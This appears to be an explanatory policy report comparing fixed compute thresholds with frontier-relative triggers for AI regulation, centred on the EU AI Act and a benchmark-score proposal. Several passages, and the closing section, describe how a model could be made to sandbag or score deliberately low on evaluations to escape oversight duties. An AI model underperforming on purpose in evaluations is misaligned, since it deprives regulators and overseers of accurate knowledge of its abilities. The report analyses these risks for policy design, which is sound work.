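# Regulatory thresholds tied to the current frontier compared with fixed thresholds

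## Fixed numbers and comparisons with existing products as legal triggers

A trigger is the condition in a legal rule that decides which products or firms the rule's duties apply to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also need a trigger, because they are mostly concerned with a small group of systems called frontier models. These are general-purpose models that can write, program and reason across many subjects, and their newest abilities are hard to predict.

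Lawmakers can set the threshold for regulating AI products in two ways. A fixed trigger is a set quantity, such as an amount of computation, that stays the same even as other products change. A reference-based trigger compares a product with one or more existing products. Such comparisons are new in AI law, but regulators have long used them for illegal drugs, medicines, medical devices and industrial emissions.

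A law that regulates "frontier models" needs to define the term, because it has no settled meaning. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, if the term were left undefined, some firms would comply with duties that do not bind them, others would break the law without knowing it, and courts would spend years deciding the scope of the rule. A clear definition has become more important as the duties have grown. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. In Congress, three bills under discussion in December 2026 would go much further and let the federal government block a dangerous model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them would require a licence before release.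 Firms facing such rules will want to know early whether they are covered.

### What a rule can measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American state laws. At 2024 rental prices, the computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $70 million, and a run one-tenth as large cost about $7 million.

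A threshold based on training compute must specify which operations count. Developers first train a model on a large amount of data (pre-training) and then refine it. In 2024, refinement usually added about 1% to the operations, but it could improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because so many firms refine the same model repeatedly. European and Californian lawmakers chose to count refinement as well.

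A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring models. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge. Benchmarks make it possible to set capability thresholds, which are triggers based on what a model can do. A rule might cover any model that gives a non-expert substantial help in making a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider capabilities a better guide to risk than compute, but compute far easier to measure. They propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests to decide which safety measures are needed.

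Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability when developers use distillation. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a second model on them, using less compute. If the strong model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the second took 10^24, the second may still come close to the first on many tasks, but a trigger at 10^25 FLOP would not cover it.

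Open-weight models raise a different problem for compute triggers, which have to specify whose operations count when one company trains another's model further. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so that anyone can run the model or train it further, while developers of closed-weight models keep them private. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, named the American startups Thinking Machines and Cursor as firms that built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. On that account, each added its own training to computation that another company had already paid for.

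### Four designs

The simplest design is a number set by statute that only the legislature can change. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, says this appeals to legislators because compute is easy to count and hard to fake. A developer can also check where it stands against the threshold without knowing anything about its rivals.

Alternatively, the legislature can set a number and let an agency update it. The European Commission has this power under the EU AI Act, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave a similar one to the US Department of Commerce. The difficulty is that updates can be slow. An American agency must normally publish its proposal, invite comments, answer them and then wait before the new rule takes effect, which *Legal Considerations* estimates takes from several months to several years. White House review can add months more. *Legal Considerations*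 also describes the US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines kept reaching the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

It is also unclear whether an agency should raise or lower the threshold. It might lower the threshold because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, or raise it because those algorithms also bring smaller firms and academic groups within reach of it. Heim and Koessler treat this as a dilemma, and they add that a regulator who learns that models of a certain size are harmless should raise the threshold for that reason alone.

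A frozen reference ties the rule to one product or date. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023 and signed by more than 31,000 people. It called on all laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The phrase worked well as a public appeal because every reader knew which product it meant, but it would have been hard to apply as a legal trigger. The letter contains no measure of power, and it asked laboratories to stop training, although nobody can test what a model can do until at least some of its training has happened. An inspector in 2023 would have had to use compute instead, and OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4.

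A comparison with a moving reference changes as new products appear. One word can determine whether the reference is fixed or moving. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting at Bletchley Park, defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities in "today's most advanced models". A companion discussion paper from the government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Seven months later, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, whose definition refers to "the most advanced models", without "today's". Koessler and colleagues infer from the change that the frontier now moves as models improve. That seems the natural reading, and the EU AI Act has a similar phrase, but the inference relies heavily on one missing word.

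### The parts of a comparison

Every reference-based trigger has to specify five things: the reference products, the measure of comparison, the margin, the date of comparison and who decides. A rule that covers any model "comparable to the best current model" settles none of them.

A rule that compares new models with the "best" existing model needs to define which model that is. It could be the best on sale or the best in existence, including one that a laboratory has built but not released. There may also be no single best model, since one may lead in programming and another in biology. One solution is an official list of existing products. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals that firms have manufactured in the country, and any substance missing from it counts as new.

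Choosing a measure of capability is also hard. Mathematics alone has several competing benchmarks, and small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, so two honest testers could rank the same two models in opposite orders. Ranking models by training compute gives more consistent results, but it makes distilled models look much weaker than they are.

A rule treats a product as "comparable" to the reference if it comes within some margin of it, which on a benchmark might mean at least nine-tenths of the leader's score. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) contains projections for compute margins of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest model. If that model took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^26, 10^26 or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the choice could determine whether the rule covers a handful of companies or many.

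"Current" could refer to the start of training, the release or the date of an inspection. The choice matters because the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Under a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, a model with a fifth of the leader's compute is covered. A year later, at that rate of growth, the same model has a twentieth of the new leader's compute and falls outside the rule. The drafters must therefore specify whether the duties attached to it lapse.

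Finally, someone has to make the comparison. The developer knows its own model best but also has the most to gain from a favorable result. An agency may lack the staff and access to run the tests. In the United States, courts increasingly decide what a vague phrase in a statute means, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* concludes that Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term.

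Existing texts vary widely in how many of these gaps they fill. The table compares the pause letter, the membership definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, and the illustrative rule in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023.

| | Future of Life Institute letter | Frontier Model Forum | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
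|---|---|---|---|
| Reference products | GPT-4 | All other models in wide deployment for at least 12 months | The largest model trained to date |
| Measure | "More powerful", with no definition | A range of benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, not named | Training compute |
| Margin | None: any excess counts | None: the model must outperform the others | One order of magnitude |
| Date | Frozen on GPT-4 | Rolling, with a 12-month delay | The start of a three-month period |
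| Who decides | Laboratories first, then governments | Not specified | A regulator |

The Forum chose the 12-month delay deliberately. It lets more than the few most capable models qualify, which suits a body recruiting members, and it gives everyone time to learn how good the reference products are.

### What follows from a match

Two rules can make the same comparison and attach opposite consequences to it. Some rules add duties when a product reaches the reference. If a model is as capable as the leading models, for example, its developer takes on duties that don't apply to weaker models, and so has a reason to make the model look weaker than it is.

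Other rules require a product to match the reference. Regulators do this when they accept a risk only if a firm uses the best available technology, one of several tests of acceptable risk that Koessler and colleagues list. Such rules can create a ratchet effect, in which a factory's unusually good performance this year may lead to a stricter standard for it next year, so its owner has some incentive to hold back.

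A third group of rules permits a product if it is similar to one already on the market, as when a regulator clears a new medical device because it resembles an older one. Applicants will want to exaggerate the similarity. If each new product can use the last approved one as its reference, the rules also allow drift, in which small differences add up over many approvals until the latest product has little in common with the original.

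### Gaming, obsolescence and enforceability

One test of any trigger, whether a fixed number or a comparison, is how easily a firm can game it by changing its legal position without changing the thing the rule is about. Compute is fairly hard to game because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer using a given algorithm cannot cut compute and keep the same ability, though distillation offers a partial way around this. Benchmarks are easier to game, because a developer can choose favourable tests or sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below true ability. With a comparison, a firm may also be able to influence the reference, which it cannot do with a fixed number. If only released models count, a leading laboratory holds the reference down by keeping its best model in-house, and a rival's release can raise the reference and immediately free weaker models from their duties.

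A trigger becomes obsolete when technology changes and it starts to cover too many products or too few. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 FLOP, and estimates put a few others above it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times the threshold in a proposed federal bill. Sacks objects that such a threshold would cover too much, imposing costs on small developers far from the frontier. The opposite worry is that efficient training and distillation will produce dangerous models below the threshold. A single number can have both problems at once. A frozen reference ages in much the same way, since a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would by now cover a great many ordinary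 products. A moving reference avoids that, but it can release a model from scrutiny merely because better ones have appeared, even if the model is as dangerous as it ever was.

Enforceability depends on whether a firm can know in advance that the rule covers it and whether an authority can prove that it does. A fixed compute threshold does well on both. Developers estimate their compute before training starts, if only to budget for it, and the companies that rent out the chips can confirm the usage without seeing the model. A moving threshold is harder on firms because they also need facts about their competitors. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that the developers of most well-known commercial models do not disclose their training compute. An authority with the power to demand those figures could calculate the threshold and publish it at regular intervals. Between publications,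 firms would in effect face a fixed number.

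## The EU AI Act: extra duties for models that match the most advanced ones

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses both a moving threshold and a fixed one. It defines the class of general-purpose models it regulates most strictly by comparison with the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to that class. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

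Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union has basic duties, such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy. The developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack. Developers of open-weight models are often exempt from the documentation duties, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

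### How a model enters the class

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the level "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the Union market, for instance through its effects on public health or security. Under these definitions, a model far behind the most advanced ones does not pose a systemic risk merely because of its capabilities, even if they could help someone cause a disaster.

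Under Article 51(1), a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The first criterion would be hard to apply on its own, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" as of the date the Act took effect. Under the recital, training compute includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

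A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, report it to two significant figures and explain their method. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they have to keep tracking compute for as long as the model exists, because later training can take it above the threshold.

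The guidelines also address two problems with counting compute, one of which is distillation. They treat everything a developer does with a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A model that a company distills from its own model therefore seems to share the original's classification, but this treatment doesn't extend to a model that a rival distills from it.

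The other problem arises when a different company modifies a model. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines, that company becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Because this threshold scales with the original model's compute, it produces an odd result at the frontier. A startup that modifies a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could use about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider, while a startup that trains its own model from scratch reaches the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

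Article 52 allows corrections in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost and energy use;
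- the kinds of input and output;
- benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the Union's market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The list includes measures of ability, size and popularity, without assigning them weights. The Commission could designate a fairly modest model because a great many businesses depend on it.

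Designation also matters for small but very capable models. As Article 51 is written, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP belongs to the class as soon as it matches the most advanced models. But the European Commission says in a footnote that, for now, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The developer could therefore owe the full set of duties without having to tell the Commission, and perhaps without realising it. In practice, the Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

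Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a set period. The recital lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission's stated aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as long as the largest training runs keep growing.

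### How the comparison and the number got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing, and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament added one in its negotiating position of 14 June 2023. This put duties on every provider of a "foundation model", defined as a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The duties did not depend on a compute threshold or on how a model compared with others, so the basic duties were the same for GPT-4 and for a much weaker foundation model.

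The comparison appeared in October 2023, when Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed dividing the models into tiers. Euractiv reported at the time that the upper tier was for "very capable" foundation models, whose capabilities went beyond the current state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Read literally, this would have covered only a model better than everything before it, and arguably only until its release made it the new state of the art. In early November, a Spanish draft instead described "high-impact" models as performing well above the average for foundation models. This was a much lower bar, because the average includes many weak models.

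France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for foundation models of any size. Talks between the institutions stalled on 10 November. In a joint paper that Reuters reported a week later, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. The startups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, hoped to compete with the American laboratories, and critics accused the governments of protecting them.

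The Commission offered a compromise that kept binding duties for the top tier and left much of the detail to codes of practice. Negotiators agreed on the rules for models during the final talks of 6 to 8 December 2023. Euractiv reported that week that the text automatically placed models above 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier and allowed designation under criteria in an annex. The final definition uses the phrase "match or exceed", which covers the leading models and any that equal them.

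Neither the articles nor the recital explains why the number is 10^25. The most likely reason is that it separated the leading models of December 2023 from the rest. President Biden's executive order had used 10^26 a few weeks earlier, a level that no publicly known model had reached. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, and the Commission said in a Q&A published just after the deal that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. If so, negotiators chose the fixed threshold by comparison, setting it just below the best models of the day. Although the definition can move with the frontier, the number will reflect the frontier of late 2023 until the Commission changes it.

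### The best now or the best so far

The Act does not specify the point in time for judging which models are "the most advanced", and the European Commission has described them in two ways. The March 2025 version of its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, attributes systemic risks mainly to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Two paragraphs later, it says the threshold is there to capture models that match "the most advanced models so far". The December 2024 version does not include "so far" in that sentence. The Commission may have added the words only to paraphrase Article 3(64), but they allow a different reading of that article.

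Suppose a model led the field in December 2024 and is still on sale in December 2026, when several newer models clearly outperform it. If the reference is the best models in December 2026, the older model no longer matches them.

"So far" could mean the highest level recorded to date. This is usually the same as the best level now available, because the newest leading models also hold the record. The two differ only if a developer withdraws a leading model from the market, which would lower the best available level but leave the record unchanged.

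"So far" could also refer to every model that has ever led the field. Those models would then stay in the class permanently, along with any new model that matches one of them. Without a starting date, this reading would be absurd, because GPT-2 was among the most advanced language models of 2019 and hobbyists can now train its equal. With a starting date, perhaps the Act's adoption, the definition would have a fixed reference point.

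| Reading of "the most advanced models" | Model that led two years ago | New model of equal ability | Effect if today's leader is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best now | Falls short | Falls short | The bar drops |
| The highest level recorded so far | Falls short | Falls short | The bar stays |
| Every model that has led so far | Still qualifies | Qualifies | None |

In its guidelines, the European Commission chose a moving reference. It says that the required level "is expected to change over time" and that it will ask whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". This rules out the third reading, at least in the Commission's enforcement policy. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

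The choice of date determines how a new model enters the class but does little to clarify how an old one leaves. A developer submits its arguments with its notification, normally before or during training. If the model is at the frontier then, the arguments fail and the duties begin. Article 52(5) lets the developer of a *designated* model request a reassessment after six months, but neither the Act nor the guidelines give this option to the developer of a model that entered through the compute presumption. That developer could argue that its model no longer meets the definition and so has left the class automatically. The wording of Article 3(64) gives this argument some support, but a cautious company would probably not stop its risk assessments because of it.

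Two equally capable models can therefore have different duties. The model from 2024 stays in the class because it was once among the best, while a competitor that reaches the same level in 2026 can try to show that it is well behind the most advanced models. This difference makes some sense if the older model has many more users, but otherwise it comes only from when each developer filed its papers.

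Under a transitional rule, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the developer of the December 2024 model may not have these duties yet. If the developer first notifies the Commission in 2027, the Commission would compare the model with those of 2027, and the developer would have a good chance of keeping it out of the class.

Whether an overtaken model should leave the class is a separate question. The Commission's questions and answers list "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" as one reason why membership may change. For example, defenders might have patched the software flaws that an older model could find. But the release of a better model does not guarantee such adaptation. The Commission could try to keep a model that is still dangerous in the class by designating it, but designation also requires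 equivalence to the same moving standard. The Commission would have to rely on the model's impact, such as its number of users, which is a poor guide to the danger of a model that few people use.

### What a rebuttal must show

The Act allows a developer to rebut the presumption "exceptionally", with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The most promising argument under the guidelines is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. A developer should support it with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts based on how performance has grown with scale in earlier models. The European Commission also strongly advises developers to describe:

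- the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques;
- the amount of training data and how they selected it;
- the expected use of tools and the length of text the model can handle at once.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's abilities. If the most advanced models are trained with around 10^27 FLOP, the developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have a strong case, since it used about one-eightieth of the compute. The case might be weak if the model was distilled, because its benchmark scores could then be close to those of the most advanced models.

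A developer cannot keep a model out of the class by promising safeguards, such as filtering dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains and needs continuous management. Safeguards count only later, as part of meeting the duties.

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend those duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or the decision turns out to rest on wrong or incomplete information. The Commission can still designate the model later.

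The test is also vague. The guidelines specify no benchmark or margin, so a developer whose model scores 85% when the leading model scores 95% cannot tell whether its own is "amongst the most advanced". A benchmark method written for the Commission's research service would make the comparison more precise, but the July 2025 guidelines did not adopt one.

The timing of the test tends to bring more models into the class. A developer may notify the Commission before training begins and release the model many months later. The Commission then compares the finished model's forecast performance with that of existing rivals, although stronger ones may be out by the time of release. A model that its developer expects to trail the leader at release might therefore appear to match the most advanced models at the time of notification.

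Developers can game a rebuttal by submitting cautious forecasts or choosing benchmarks on which the model does badly. The duty to notify again limits this somewhat, because the Commission has grounds to reopen the case if the model later performs far better than forecast. The Commission can also run its own tests, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to demand the model's weights, access to its internal state and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder to prepare a model for their questions.

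The word "exceptionally" fits the situation less and less well. In December 2023 nearly every model above 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier, so a successful rebuttal would have been unusual. As the leading models moved towards 10^27 FLOP, the threshold came to include many models that plainly do not match them, and forecasters expect the number to keep growing. On the Commission's own interpretation, a large share of these models' developers could make a reasonable case for release from the extra duties. Some may prefer to accept the duties, because a rebuttal requires them to disclose a lot of technical detail and argue that their own model is not among the best.

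### Lighter duties for models "similarly safe or safer"

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains a second comparison. Developers can voluntarily sign the code as one way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter spares developers some of the work if their model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. Developers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for reduced work on cyberattacks but not biological weapons.

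A model can normally serve as the reference for a given risk once it has been through the Code's full assessment, its developer has found the risk acceptable and the AI Office has received the report. Models that were on the market before the chapter appeared can serve without going through that process. In either case, the company relying on the reference model must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, companies are presumed to know enough about their own models and about models whose parameters they can inspect, so in practice most developers will compare a new model with one of their own.

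The new model then has to meet three conditions. It must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. Its scores on relevant benchmarks that are relatively quick to run must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. And the developer must not know of any other change, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, that could be expected to raise the risk. If all three hold, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code generally requires for that risk.

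Unlike the Act's definition, this rule uses a fixed reference, so it does not become easier to meet when a competitor releases a stronger model. A fixed reference suits the rule's purpose, because an evaluator's findings about one model remain informative about another that can do no more harm. The rule is useful mainly for smaller or cheaper versions of existing products, because a new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor on the relevant tests and therefore need the full evaluation.

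The incentive to sandbag is strong here as well, since low scores on dangerous tasks save the developer time and help it avoid outside scrutiny. Negligible increases could add up if each new model became the reference for the next, but this drift is a smaller danger because a newer model must complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference. The exception for older models is harder to defend. It treats a model as a safe point of comparison partly because it was already on sale, unless the developer has reason to believe its risks are unacceptable.

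### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office held technical discussions with the developers of the most advanced models, most of which had signed the Code. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, calls these discussions the "first tool of choice" even after August 2026. If they are not enough, the AI Office can demand information or access to a model, order measures to reduce risks, fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

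The first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent questions to providers of general-purpose models, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office asked providers in the systemic-risk class additional questions about risk management, so the classification already has practical consequences, even though these were only requests for information.

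The Commission's public tone sharpened in September after incidents involving OpenAI's autonomous agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that developers needed to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

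Its capacity to compare models is more modest. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can draw on outside evaluators and on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A team of that size could examine a few disputed models closely but would struggle if dozens of developers filed detailed rebuttals in the same year. The fixed presumption spares it that work only as long as most developers accept their classification.

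As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII, any decision on a rebuttal or any fine under these rules. Rebuttals contain business secrets, so some may have been filed and decided without publicity. The threshold remains at 10^25. Lawmakers could have changed it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission's proposal failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes many other articles but leaves Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The Commission can still raise the threshold by delegated act. Until it does, developers well behind the frontier have to notify, and those that want to leave the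 class have to prove how far behind they are.

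## A European proposal to measure models against a reference model

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines name a benchmark or a margin. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, three outside researchers, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), suggest reducing a model's results on several benchmarks to a single score. A regulator would then pick a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

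The researchers wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which published it in October 2025. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects this study and five companion studies to inform work under the Act, but the views in this study are the researchers' own.

### One score from four benchmarks

For their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four public benchmarks:

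- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten possible answers each;
- GPQA-diamond, whose science questions can take a human expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

The researchers combine the four benchmark results using principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so the results partly repeat the same information. The method finds the weighted sum of the results that spreads the models out the most. They treat this sum, the first principal component, as a measure of general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variation in their data. The rest comes from individual models' strengths and weaknesses and from measurement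 error.

Before calculating the weights, they rescale every benchmark by its average and its spread, so that none dominates merely because its results vary widely. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the sample a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' raw results vary least on it. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the total. The researchers expect a plain average to produce much the same ranking, and they offer a version with roughly equal weights for regulators who want something easier to explain.

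In the example, the reference model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Its score of 0.99 becomes the threshold. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models.

| | Weight | GPT-4o | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
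| Score | | 0.99 | 1.74 | 0.73 |
| High-impact capabilities? | | Yes | Yes | No |

Model B would cross the threshold if it scored nine percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond. The published weights have only two decimal places, and with them GPT-4o's own score is 0.98, just under the threshold it defines, so a legal version would need more precise weights.

The choice of reference model matters much more than the exact weights. Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold if the reference is GPT-4o, six if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two if it is o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority. They call GPT-4o an arbitrary example and suggest OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic references for July 2025. The Commission would therefore still have to decide which models are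 "the most advanced", and the formula would then apply that decision consistently.

### Screening and measurement error

To save weaker models the cost of a full evaluation, the study proposes three steps, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is out.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
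3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the combined score.

On the study's data, the MMLU-Pro step alone would have removed 19 of the 33 models and none of the nine that reached the threshold. The second step needs tighter drafting, because it is unclear whether a model is removed if it misses one cut-off or only if it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the sample, scored 36% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, so whether its developer has to continue depends on which reading applies.

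The third step would also include parts of two benchmarks that the worked example omits. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and MLE-Bench tests whether it can do machine-learning work. Both require the model to act as an agent, using tools over many steps, which makes them the most expensive tests in the set. Adding them would require recalculating all the weights.

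In an annex, the researchers test how sensitive the ranking is to errors in the results and to the choice of benchmarks and models. They measure the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result, tau was 0.97. With errors twice as large, it was 0.91, which means that about 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Dropping any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two gave 0.80 to 0.88. When they calculated the weights from only three of the 33 models, tau averaged 0.81.

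Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. But a regulator has to decide whether a particular model is above or below the threshold, and even with a stable ranking, that is hard to tell for the several models close to it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, so about half a percentage point more on each benchmark would have brought it level with GPT-4o. Random errors of 2.5 points per benchmark typically shift the combined score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between the two models. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring more repeat runs, or by setting a margin around the threshold and examining any model inside it more closely.

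Some of the underlying data is also plainly wrong. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, as scoring 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview. The score may come from a failed run, or it may be a statistical estimate the researchers used to fill in a missing entry. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say a real one would have to be far more rigorous.

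### Updates every six months

The study recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. At each review, the authority would decide which models count as the most advanced and set the threshold between the least capable of those and the most capable of the rest. Models that fall below a raised threshold would lose their high-impact status. Between reviews, developers would know the exact number they have to stay under.

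The AI Act may not allow such quick changes. Each revision to a delegated act would face an objection period. Guidelines are faster to change but are not binding.

### How a developer could score too low

A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties has three main ways to lower its model's score. It can train the model to do badly, either on all the benchmarks or only on the one that lowers the total most. It can test the model in a way that doesn't bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it poor tools or too little room to reason. Or it can train the model directly on the test questions, a familiar method for raising scores that can lower them just as effectively.

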